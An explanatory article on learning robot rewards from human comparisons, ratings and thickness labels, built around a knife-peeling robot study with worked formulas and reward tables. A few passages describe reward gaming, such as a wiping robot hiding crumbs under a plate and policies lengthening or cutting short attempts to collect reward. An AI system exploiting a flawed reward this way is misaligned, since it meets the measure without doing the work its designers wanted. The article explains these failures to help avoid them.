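# Training robots with a reward learned from human preference labels and quantitative task metrics

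## Why do some robot tasks need human judgement as well as measurement?

In robot learning, engineers fit a robot's behaviour to data instead of programming every movement by hand. Much of that data comes from people, who either show the robot how to do a task or judge how well it did one. For some tasks, a sensor can check the result. A camera, for example, can detect whether a robot has put a mug on a shelf. Peeling fruit and plating food are harder to assess this way, because an attempt can pass every sensor check and still look like poor work to anyone watching. For such tasks, researchers increasingly ask people to compare or grade a robot's attempts, fit a model to their answers, and then train the robot towards behaviour that the model scores highly. Some of these systems also use quantities that an instrument could in principle measure, such as the thickness of a slice.

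### How a robot learns a kitchen task

A *policy* is the program that chooses a robot's next action based on what the robot senses. For a robot holding a knife, the input might be a camera image and a force reading, and the output a small movement of the blade. A tenth of a second later, the program runs again on a new image. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the robot sensed and did during one attempt, such as one pass of the knife along a cucumber. Researchers call a trajectory a *rollout* when the policy, rather than a person, controlled the robot.

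*Imitation learning* builds a policy from demonstrations, which are trajectories that an expert (usually a person) produced. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, lay it out as a short recipe: collect demonstrations, choose a model such as a neural network, define a loss that measures the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and adjust the model to shrink that gap. With squared error as the loss, the model's parameters $\theta$ should minimise

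$$\sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - u_i \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is what the robot sensed at some moment, $u_i$ is what the expert did at that moment, and $\pi_\theta(x_i)$ is what the policy would do.

When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, nobody has to write the skill down. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which most people can show but few could specify. But copying has two weaknesses that matter for a peeling robot. First, small errors build up. If the blade starts slightly too high, the next camera image looks a little unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the next action is a little worse, and the knife drifts further from anything the expert did. Second, the formula above gives every recorded action the same weight, so a tired operator's ragged stroke counts as much as a clean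 one.

*Reinforcement learning* uses a *reward*, a number that scores what the robot did at each step. Training adjusts the policy to make the total, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, as high as possible on average, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that the expert demonstrates in imitation learning but can evaluate in reinforcement learning, giving positive rewards for good actions and negative ones for bad.

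A person cannot practically score every step of a long training run, so engineers usually write a formula for the reward. But if a table-wiping robot earns a point for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view, it scores as well by pushing crumbs under a plate as by picking them up. Gammelli and colleagues warn more generally that rewards are hard to design and that optimisation can exploit a flawed reward in ways its designers never wanted. Gao and colleagues add that a measured reward does not protect any condition left unmeasured. A computer can calculate the distance between a cup and a shelf from their positions, but it needs other evidence to determine whether the cup is clean.

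A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts how highly a person would score a behaviour. For example, a cook might grade a few hundred of a robot's attempts at plating a salad, and engineers could fit a neural network to the grades so that it can score further plates without the cook. *Finetuning* means training an already working policy a little further on a new signal, as when a robot that can slice tomatoes learns to slice them thinner. The *base policy* is the policy before finetuning, trained only by imitation. Gao and colleagues recommend reward-based finetuning when outcomes are easier to judge than actions are to label. Peeling is such a task, because a torn strip of skin is easy to spot, while few people could say how much force the blade should have applied twelve seconds into the stroke.

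*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the long-standing idea of learning rewards from human judgement works with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network fitted to their choices then supplied the reward for simulated robots and Atari games. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time.

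### A robot that peels with a knife

Christiano and colleagues motivated their work with the example of a robot that scrambles an egg or cleans a table, but they ran their experiments only in simulation. *How to Peel with a Knife* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that peels cucumbers, apples and potatoes with an ordinary knife.

Lin and colleagues deliberately chose a knife over a vegetable peeler. A peeler mechanically fixes the depth and angle of its blade, but with a knife the robot has to control depth, angle and force along a curved surface, where the boundary between skin and flesh is thin and varies from one potato to the next. They define the basic unit of the task as one stroke along the long axis of the produce, the longest line through its centre. The robot repeats these strokes around the circumference until it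 has covered a full side. A good stroke is smooth and removes a thin, continuous layer of skin without cutting into the flesh.

The robot is a Kinova Gen3, an arm with seven joints. A custom mount at its end holds the knife and two small cameras that capture colour and depth. Because the robot always peels in the same direction, one camera records the surface just ahead of the cut and the other the surface just behind it. A sensor between the arm and the knife measures forces and torques. The policy issues a target movement ten times a second, and a separate controller running 500 times a second tracks that target while letting the arm give way slightly on contact.

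To collect demonstrations, a person steered the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves and twists in every direction. Lin and colleagues had first tried other methods on cucumbers, with ten strokes each. Steering with a virtual-reality controller gave mostly failed peels, because hands shake and the tracking is noisy. Guiding the arm by hand took about 14 seconds a stroke, compared with 46 for the SpaceMouse, and the peels were nearly as good. But when the robot replayed those hand-guided motions on its own, every attempt failed, because the recordings contained the arm's positions but not how stiffly or softly it had pressed against the cucumber while a person guided it.

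The final training sets held 50 strokes for cucumber, 150 for apple and 200 for potato. A potato yields about six strokes, so the potato set used roughly 33 potatoes. These sets are small for a neural network, which limits what the network can learn from any later judgement of the strokes.

Lin and colleagues trained a base diffusion policy on each set. The method comes from *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which tested it on 15 tasks in simulation and on real robots. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers in place of an action. A network uses the current guess, the camera images and other sensor readings to estimate how much of the guess is noise. The program removes part of that noise and repeats the process until a usable action remains. *Score and Distribution Matching Policy* (2024) gives the update rule for one such step. This procedure helps because demonstrations often contain several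 good ways to do the same thing, such as lifting a cup by the handle or by the rim. A network that predicts the average of the two may make the gripper close on nothing, while a policy that starts from random noise can settle on one.

For peeling, the inputs are force readings, depth images and greyscale camera images. The potato policy succeeded in four of five trials with greyscale images but failed all five with colour images. Lin and colleagues attribute this to greyscale images making the network rely more on the potato's shape and less on the texture of its skin. Five trials is thin evidence, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

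### What thickness misses, and what an overall grade misses

The base policy can already peel, but making it peel well requires a way to tell a good stroke from a mediocre one. The thickness of the peeled strip is the obvious candidate, because it is clearly defined geometrically at every point and is most of what people mean by waste.

Two strips from the same cucumber can both have the correct thickness everywhere, even if one runs the full length and the other stops a third of the way along, where the blade slipped out. A score that averages thickness along the strip would rate them the same. It would also give that rating to a strip that broke in two places, or one with a torn, wavy edge. Lin and colleagues also had an expert give each whole peel an *overall score* from 0 to 9 for its appearance. A "short, thin" peel gets 5 and a "long, thin" one gets 9.

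Neither length nor thickness always takes priority in the middle of that scale. A "long, thick" peel scores 7, above the short thin one, so length outweighs thickness in that comparison. But a "mid, thin" peel scores 8, above the long thick one, so a moderate loss of length lowers the score less than a thick cut does.

A gauge could easily measure the length of a peel. The project page for *How to Peel with a Knife* argues that smoothness, continuity and the absence of blemishes are much harder to capture in conventional metrics. Even with perfect instruments, somebody would still have to decide how many millimetres of length make up for a torn edge. That decision is a human judgement, whether someone makes it by grading peels or by setting a coefficient in a formula.

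If the reward used only the grade and left out thickness, it would be hard to tell which actions in a stroke were good. A demonstrated cucumber stroke lasts about 46 seconds, so at ten actions a second, a single grade covers about 460 actions. If the blade runs perfectly for 30 seconds, then digs in and tears the strip, the low grade applies equally to the 300 good actions and the bad ones that followed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It would shrink with enough attempts, because good actions would appear more often in highly graded strokes and the accidents would average out, but two hundred strokes from 33 potatoes are probably not enough.

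A preference label alone also doesn't explain why a person preferred one attempt over another. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people add reasons to their preferences using tags such as "safety" or "smoothness". These tags still apply to the whole attempt, so they don't show which second of it went wrong.

Thickness labels add information about timing that the overall score lacks. In the peeling study, the expert labelled every half-second of a stroke with one of six thickness categories, around 90 labels for a typical cucumber stroke, and the reward is mostly a weighted sum of those labels and the overall score. The expert chose each category by looking at the wrist-camera images, without measuring the peel, so the "quantitative" half of the reward is a human estimate of a quantity that an instrument could measure.

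### Whose judgement counts as "subjective quality"

Lin and colleagues call the quality of a peel subjective, which can mean that a person has to judge it by looking because no instrument measures it, or that the judgement depends on who is looking.

Food science uses separate methods to describe a product and to find out how much people like it. For a descriptive analysis, *Sensorial Perception of Astringency* explains, researchers select a panel of judges and train them to use a common vocabulary and scale, so that the panel works like a measuring instrument. A consumer test, according to *Role of Sensory Evaluation in Consumer Acceptance of Plant-Based Meat Analogs*, usually takes more than 100 untrained participants, who report how much they like the product, often on a nine-point scale from "like extremely" to "dislike extremely". Disagreement among these participants shows how preferences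 vary among the public.

Junge, Thuruthel and Iida trained a robot at the University of Cambridge to cook omelettes using feedback from the people who ate them. The robot cooked with one group of settings, tasters scored the results, and a statistical procedure used the scores to choose better settings. Because people can eat only a limited number of omelettes, the procedure drew as much information as it could from each sample. In the University of Cambridge's *A good egg*, Iida described the dish as "easy to make, but difficult to make well". Cambridge Network's announcement of the project, also titled *A good egg*, adds that there is no universal solution because taste is not universal.

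The grading in the peeling study resembles that of a trained panel. One expert annotator applied one fixed rubric to every stroke, and "subjective quality" means quality according to that rubric. Lin and colleagues say they did not try to model the preferences of different users. This makes the learning problem much simpler, because there is a single target and any difference between the expert's grades for two near-identical strokes is error. When tastes vary, two people may grade the same dish differently without either being wrong, and a reward fitted to their average may describe a dish that neither of them wants. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses this separate problem of learning a representative reward from people whose preferences diverge.

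One person graded the peels, rather than a panel, so we cannot tell from the study how closely a second expert using the same rubric would have agreed. Lin and colleagues list disagreement between annotators and adapting the reward to other users among their open questions. A cook who would rather lose some flesh than leave any skin behind would need a different rubric, and someone would have to relabel the strokes.

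## How are comparisons and ratings turned into a reward model?

A person judges each peeling stroke as a whole, either by saying which of two strokes is better or by giving one a rating, such as 7. Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, so the reward model, usually a neural network, takes what the robot sensed and did at step $t$ and outputs a number $\hat r_t$. The sum of these numbers over a stroke is its total score, the *return*. In the basic method, training uses no labels for individual steps and adjusts the network until the returns fit people's answers. The measure of fit depends on whether people compared strokes or rated them one at a time.

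### Fitting a reward to comparisons

For comparisons, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into scores. It gives the probability that a person will prefer attempt A to attempt B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two returns. If they are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer. A gap of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring attempt 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Say three strokes have returns of 2, 1 and 0. The model then predicts 73% for the first over the second, 73% for the second over the third, and 88% for the first over the third, even if nobody ever saw that last pair. Christiano and colleagues liken these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often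 one beats the other.

To fit the network, engineers minimise

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r_t^{A} - \sum_t \hat r_t^{B}\Big),$$

where A is the attempt that the person preferred in each pair. This loss is the negative log-likelihood, so the lowest value belongs to the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable. If the network already has A ahead by 1, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it has B ahead by 1, the pair adds 1.31, and if B is ahead by 2, it adds 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that two clips were equally good, which they counted as half a vote each way, and they threw out pairs that a person could not compare.

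Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 100 to both returns doesn't change the formula's result, so a comparison doesn't show whether both peels were ruined or both were superb. This matters when a policy can decide how long an attempt lasts. If people compared clips of equal length, adding a small constant to every step's reward doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels out. But a robot trained on that reward gets more reward by taking longer if the constant is positive, and by stopping early if it is negative.

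Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward if people never contradict each other. When 73% of answers favour A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. When every answer favours A, a larger gap always gives a lower loss. Increasing the gap from 2 to 4, for example, cuts the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, and the gap keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large rewards limits it. A large gap may therefore show only that a difference was easy to see. If one strip is plainly a centimetre longer than another, everyone will pick it, and the model may learn a large gap for a small improvement.

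The formula also assumes that people choose by adding up how good each moment was. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, which found that *regret* predicts people's choices better. Regret is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. For example, two clips might show the knife removing the same amount of skin, but in one the blade has begun to tilt into the flesh. Their sums could be equal, yet most people would choose the clip without the tilt because that stroke can still end well.

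### Fitting a reward to ratings

With ratings, the obvious approach is to predict the number. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained the network to minimise the mean squared error

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(v_i - \sum_t \hat r_t^{(i)}\Big)^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the rating of attempt $i$. A stroke with a rating of 7 and a predicted return of 5.5 adds 2.25 to the sum. This settles both the zero point and the scale, because a return of 7 now means "as good as the things people rated 7".

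Using ratings directly as rewards assumes that the steps between them are equal, which they may not be. A rating scale is *ordinal*, meaning that it ranks results without fixing how much better one is than another. An expert might move from 3 to 4 for a slightly less ragged edge but keep 9 for a peel without any flaw. Suppose one policy produces peels rated 3 and 8, while another produces peels rated 5 and 6. Both average 5.5. Squaring the ratings preserves their order, but the first policy then averages 36.5 and the second 30.5. Taking square roots also preserves the order, but gives the second policy the higher average. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the spacing of the scale can determine which behaviour the robot learns.

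*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats ratings as classes such as "bad", "ok" and "good" instead of numbers. The method rescales the clips' predicted returns to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into one band per class, so that each band holds as many clips as the person put in that class. If the person rated 60 of 100 clips "bad", the first boundary falls between the 60th and 61st lowest returns. Training then raises the predicted probability of the class the person chose for each clip. That probability is highest when the clip's return is in the middle of the class's band, so training pulls all the "good" clips towards one value even though some are better than others.

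Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, drop the bands and use only the order of the classes. Each training step draws one trajectory from every class, computes the predicted returns and ranks them from 0 upwards. The loss compares each trajectory's rank $\hat R(\tau_i)$ with its class $c(\tau_i)$:

$$L_{\text{rMSE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\big)^2.$$

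Suppose a person put three trajectories in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The network ranks the best one correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. If the order is right, the loss is zero however far apart the returns are. Ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers, which gives training no useful gradient, so the method uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

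Kharyal and colleagues prove that, with exact ranks, a reward minimises this loss if and only if it puts every pair of trajectories from different classes in the person's order. The proof assumes that the person rates without error according to a fixed hidden reward, but real raters are inconsistent. Because the loss uses only the order, a reward fitted this way can place the "good" strokes above the "ok" ones without determining how good either group is. It therefore loses the absolute information that makes ratings attractive.

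Kharyal and colleagues also tested the method with eight human raters, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks: Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot hops. The raters chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some raters put only one trajectory in a class. The researchers trained five reward models on each person's ratings, then a separate policy on each model. Policies learned faster and reached higher scores with the ranking loss than with the method of White and colleagues, and the difference was statistically significant in both tasks. Raters reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

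Those scores came from the simulator's built-in reward, though, and participants often gave different ratings to trajectories that it scored alike. Both error and taste may contribute to these differences. The experiment shows that the ranking loss recovers a known goal from messy ratings. To find out whether each participant got the behaviour they wanted, researchers would need a different test, such as showing participants the finished policies.

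### What each label costs and carries

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that a comparison between two attempts carries at most one bit of information. A rating on ten levels could carry up to 3.3 bits, but in practice it carries less because people use the levels unevenly. For example, if nine in ten attempts are bad, a "good or bad" rating carries less than half a bit on average.

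Uneven classes also disrupt training. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that early in training, when nearly every attempt is bad, some batches contain only one class and the network learns to predict "bad" for everything. The ratings in that study came from an AI model that reads images and text, but a human rater watching a beginner robot would see the same run of failures. Drawing examples from every class in each batch fixed the problem. The ranking loss does this automatically, but a trajectory that is alone in its class then appears in every training step, so one careless rating can have a lot of influence.

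White and colleagues directly tested ratings against comparisons by having 20 people train simulated robots, spending 30 minutes on each method in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and the ratings had two levels. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute, but 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison covers two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing, about 17, but a comparison carries at most one bit of information, the same as a two-level rating. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally.

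The effect on the robots was smaller. Ratings did about as well as comparisons on Cheetah, a running task, and similarly or better on Swimmer. White and colleagues report a consistent advantage for ratings among the three best participants in each task, but this is weak evidence because those participants were picked after the fact. In a separate test on Cheetah, where one of the researchers gave the ratings, three to seven rating classes worked better than two or eight. The user study may therefore have used a number of classes that works less well.

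Comparisons are sometimes faster than ratings. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) tested both methods on computer-generated gestures that accompany speech, and comparisons took about 6 seconds less per page. People also agreed with each other more when comparing, with a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.23 against 0.14, though both figures are low. Comparisons may be slower in other tests partly because the options are more alike. On Cheetah, where many clips looked nearly the same, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can answer it, so they designed their system to favour questions that people find easy.

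The best evidence on whether people agree more when comparing or rating comes from outside robotics. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings, with five experts judging each painting on five qualities. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but comparisons still produced higher agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers.

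Their solution used comparisons to order the paintings and the ratings on which experts agreed most to fix the 1-to-5 scale. Without those ratings as anchors, the average difference between the scores produced by two standard ways of converting comparisons rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points. For a robot, this approach would mean comparing many peels and rating a few clear cases, such as a flawless strip and a shredded one.

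*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) found a related gap between scores and preferences on real robots. Evaluators at seven universities ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, scored each from 0 to 100 for progress, and said which they preferred. They regularly gave both policies the same score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Evaluators could base their preference on anything they noticed, whereas even a finer progress scale wouldn't have helped much because it wouldn't measure speed or confidence.

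In simulations, neither ratings nor comparisons are consistently better. Metz and colleagues generated ratings, comparisons and four other types of feedback from known rewards in ten simulated environments. Other types often matched or beat comparisons, and adding errors to the labels hurt both ratings and comparisons. However, simulated labels take no time or patience to produce, and these are a large part of the difference between the two methods when a person has many videos to judge.

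### Spreading a verdict over the steps

In both the comparison loss and the squared-error loss, an attempt's step rewards matter only through their sum. If a peel should have a return of 2, the loss is the same whether each of its 460 steps earns about 0.004 or one step earns 2 and the rest earn nothing. When the predicted return is too high, training pushes every step's reward down equally hard. The credit assignment problem therefore arises with both comparisons and grades.

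Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the step rewards that a standard comparison-trained model produced for a simulated arm closing a box. The rewards were almost flat, while the true reward changed sharply at the moments that mattered. They explain that the loss stops separating two attempts once the preferred one is ahead. More precisely, the gradient that pushes their returns apart shrinks but never reaches zero, falling from 0.5 when the returns are equal to 0.12 at a gap of 2 and below 0.01 at a gap of 5. A tiny advantage at each step is enough to build that gap, so training does little to make the model identify the decisive moment. *PRIMT* (2025) shows that step rewards can also fluctuate in ways unrelated to progress, even when the model captures people's preferences between whole trajectories.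 A reward model can therefore pass a test on pairs of attempts but still be a poor guide to the next action.

The remedy in the box-closing study uses a demonstration. For each step of a labelled attempt, a program finds the most similar step in an expert's demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. Steps closer to the expert's behaviour get a larger weight,

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\tau}},$$

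where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer steps. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ in place of the plain one. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, the robot's success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. The gain varied a lot between tasks. Pulling a lever already worked 98% of the time without the weights, and on pulling a handle another method did better, with 61% against 53%.

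The weights can cause training to penalize the wrong part of a failed attempt. If a stroke goes well for 30 seconds and then tears, the torn part gets little weight because it is far from anything the expert did. When that stroke loses a comparison, training mostly lowers the reward for the good part. Other comparisons may correct this, because similar good steps also appear in winning strokes, but a small dataset contains few such corrections.

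Another option is to judge shorter clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that short segments make credit assignment easier. A judgment of a two-second clip of peeling covers 20 actions instead of 460. But short clips work poorly for qualities of the whole peel, such as whether the strip will come off in one piece, because two seconds of video can't show them.

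People can also mark where a robot made mistakes. For *Grana*, a reward model from Nvidia and two American universities, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to mark the end of each subtask and any stretch of poor execution. Annotators label a stretch "suboptimal" if the work is clumsy, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle, and "regressed" if it undoes progress, such as dropping the screw. Unmarked stretches count as normal. A fixed rule then turns the marks into a progress score for every frame. If assembling a model aeroplane takes nine subtasks, a robot that has finished six and is halfway through the seventh scores 6.5/9. If it drops the screw, the score falls to 6/9, which preserves credit for the finished subtasks, and rises again as the robot retries.

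To see how much work this takes, Cao and colleagues had 12 annotators label 100 trajectories in four ways. Two reviewers checked each annotation, and the acceptance rate is the share of annotations that followed the instructions and needed no revision.

| What annotators provided | Minutes of work per minute of video | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical progress scores | 2.6 | 76% |
| Windows of poor execution | 1.4 | 90% |
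| Subtask boundaries | 1.1 | 96% |
| Boundaries and windows | 1.5 | 90% |

At these rates, the 50 cucumber strokes in the peeling study, about 38 minutes of video, would take 100 minutes to score numerically and 58 minutes to mark with boundaries and windows. Marking only the boundaries is faster but misses failures in the middle of a subtask. The acceptance rate measures whether annotators followed the protocol, which is easier when the protocol requires less, so it doesn't show that the marks are more accurate than the scores.

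Cao and colleagues also tested whether step-level progress helps when every attempt succeeds and the final outcome can't distinguish between them. They collected 12 successful attempts at each of two assembly tasks and retrained the robot on these and 20 earlier demonstrations, giving more weight to actions that raised the predicted progress. Compared with weighting every action equally, this raised the success rate from 50% to 75% on the aeroplane and from 42% to 67% on a toy car. Each figure comes from 12 trials, so the difference is three successes per task, which is in the expected direction but could easily be luck.

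Marks like these would suit part of the peeling problem, since an annotator could easily flag the second when a blade dug in. But Grana gives a finished subtask full progress whether the work was neat or ragged, so a torn strip that removed all the skin would end with the same score as a perfect one. Someone would still have to judge how the whole peel looks.

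## How did the knife-peeling reward combine thickness with overall appearance?

Lin and colleagues use lookup tables to convert the thickness labels for each half second of a stroke, and the stroke's overall score, into numbers between 0 and 1. A short formula then combines these numbers into a reward for each time step. Because every step has its own target, training doesn't have to spread a single score over hundreds of actions.

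The tables cover apple and potato. Cucumber peeling had little room to improve, because the policy trained only on demonstrations already succeeded every time, with an average overall score of 8.5 out of 9.

### A thickness category for every half-second

The expert judged each half-second segment against a "nominal" thickness, the one the strip ought to have. The category then gives the thickness value, $R_{\text{quant}}$:

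| Thickness category | Value on apple | Value on potato |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Above nominal | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slightly above nominal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nominal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Below nominal | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| N/A | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"N/A" presumably covers moments with no strip to judge, such as the approach before the blade starts cutting. If so, a harmless approach receives zero reward, the same as a gouge.

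On an apple, a strip that is slightly too thick keeps 0.8 while one that is too thin gets 0.3, so the reward favours erring on the thick side. On a potato, both get 0.5. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the skin, saying that a given thickness is penalised more on a thin-skinned apple than on a potato. Every "too thick" category scores at least as high on an apple as on a potato, but the explanation still works if the categories begin at different thicknesses. For example, a 2-millimetre strip that counted as "above nominal" on an apple but "nominal" on a potato would earn 0.3 on the apple and 1.0 on the potato. The appendix that sets out the reward gives no boundaries in millimetres, so another laboratory could copy the values but not reproduce the categories.

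Every frame in a segment starts with the segment's value, which would make the reward jump at each boundary. To soften the jumps, neighbouring segments overlap by $O = 3$ frames, and the values in the overlap are a blend:

$$r_i = (1-\beta_i)\, r_{\text{prev}} + \beta_i\, r_{\text{next}}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{i+1}{O+1}, \quad i = 0, 1, 2.$$

When an excessive segment follows a nominal one, the thickness value falls in steps from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0.

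The stated segment length of 15 frames is hard to reconcile with the rest of the description. Fifteen frames last half a second at 30 frames per second, but 1.5 seconds at the robot's data rate of 10 per second. The difference matters because a label applies to a whole segment and can't show where within it a fault occurred.

### One score for the whole peel

The overall score has a table of its own, which is the same for apple and potato. It gives the second number, $R_{\text{qual}}$:

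| Overall score | Description | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | discard | 0.0 |
| 1 | too low | 0.1 |
| 2 | too high | 0.2 |
| 3 | too short | 0.3 |
| 4 | short, thick | 0.4 |
| 5 | short, thin | 0.5 |
| 6 | mid, thick | 0.6 |
| 7 | long, thick | 0.8 |
| 8 | mid, thin | 0.9 |
| 9 | long, thin | 1.0 |

"Too low" means the blade cut too deep, and "too high" means it failed to keep contact. A gouge therefore ranks below a missed stroke, which the robot can repeat. When Lin and colleagues compared ways of collecting demonstrations, they counted any score above 3 as a success, so a short, thick peel passes. The values rise by 0.1 from each score to the next, except from 6 to 7, where they rise by 0.2. Going from a medium to a long strip is therefore worth twice as much as going from the highest failing score to the lowest passing one.

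The score is supposed to reflect qualities such as consistency and smoothness, but none of the ten descriptions mentions them. The descriptions refer to depth, length and thickness, which could be measured with a ruler and a caliper. The expert may well have marked down a long, thin strip with a ragged edge, but the written scale has no rule for how much to deduct, so smoothness affects the reward only through the expert's own judgment.

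Thickness affects the reward twice. A long apple peel that is too thick gets a lower reward for its segments and a lower overall score, 7 instead of 9.

### Joining the two numbers

The combined reward at each time step is

$$r = \begin{cases} R_{\text{quant}} & \text{if } R_{\text{quant}} < 0.1,\\ \alpha R_{\text{quant}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{qual}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.85$ for apple and $0.75$ for potato.

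A segment of nominal thickness in a peel that the expert scored 4 ("short, thick") gets a reward of 0.85 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91 on an apple and 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85 on a potato. An excessively thick segment gets 0 on either, however good the whole peel looks.

Suppose an apple stroke runs at nominal thickness until the blade digs in near the end, and the finished peel gets an overall score of 4. The good frames receive a reward of 0.91 and the gouged frames receive 0, apart from the few blended frames in between. If the reward were based only on the overall score, every frame would receive 0.4.

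The next table gives the lowest and highest reward that each thickness category can earn, depending on the overall score:

| Thickness category | Apple | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| Slightly above nominal | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Below nominal | 0.255 to 0.405 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Above nominal | 0.255 to 0.405 | 0.075 to 0.325 |
| Excessive or N/A | 0 | 0 |

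The overall score can change an apple reward by at most 0.15 and a potato reward by at most 0.25. Except with blended frames, this is too little to lift a frame above one with a better thickness value, so the overall score only separates frames with the same thickness value. For example, a nominal frame in an apple peel marked "discard" earns 0.85, while a slightly thick frame in a flawless peel earns 0.83.

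The smallest gap between two non-zero thickness values for apple is 0.2, so thickness always outweighs overall appearance if $0.2\alpha > 1-\alpha$, which means an $\alpha$ above 0.833. For potato, the smallest gap is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.714. Both chosen weights are slightly above their thresholds. That may be a coincidence, but with $\alpha = 0.8$ on apple, a slightly thick frame in a perfect peel would get a reward of 0.84, higher than the 0.80 for a nominal frame in a discarded peel.

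A tear in a strip of the right thickness therefore lowers the reward very little. If the segments around the tear are still labelled nominal, only the overall score can reflect it. On an apple, this lowers the reward by at most 0.15, and by the same amount for every nominal frame in the stroke, including those recorded long before the strip tore.

A segment earns no reward if its thickness value is below 0.1. Apart from blended frames, this affects only segments labelled excessive or N/A, because no category has a value between 0 and 0.1. Without the threshold, a gouge in an otherwise perfect potato peel would earn 0.25, more than the 0.175 that an "above nominal" segment earns in a peel scored 4. "Above nominal" segments on potato have a value of exactly 0.1, so they still get credit for the look of the whole peel.

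### What people set by hand

Lin and colleagues describe the tables as "ordered by physical desirability rather than free hyperparameters", but physical desirability determines only the order of the values, not the spacing between them. Few people would dispute that the nominal thickness should score highest or that the value should fall as the strip gets thicker or thinner. "Slightly above nominal" is worth 0.8 in one table and 0.5 in the other, and both values fit that order.

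For each kind of produce, people chose the three intermediate thickness values, the weight $\alpha$ and what counts as nominal. They also set the values for the overall score, the threshold and the smoothing by hand, but used the same ones for apple and potato. A robot that peels carrots would need new produce-specific choices and new labels. The reward is therefore learned only in the sense that a network learns to predict it, while people specified how thickness trades against appearance.

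### A judgement of thickness

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues describe the reward as a combination of "quantitative task metrics" and "qualitative human feedback". They note on the project page that peel thickness can be measured objectively, but the expert who gave the overall score also estimated the thickness by eye, so both parts of the reward are one person's judgement.

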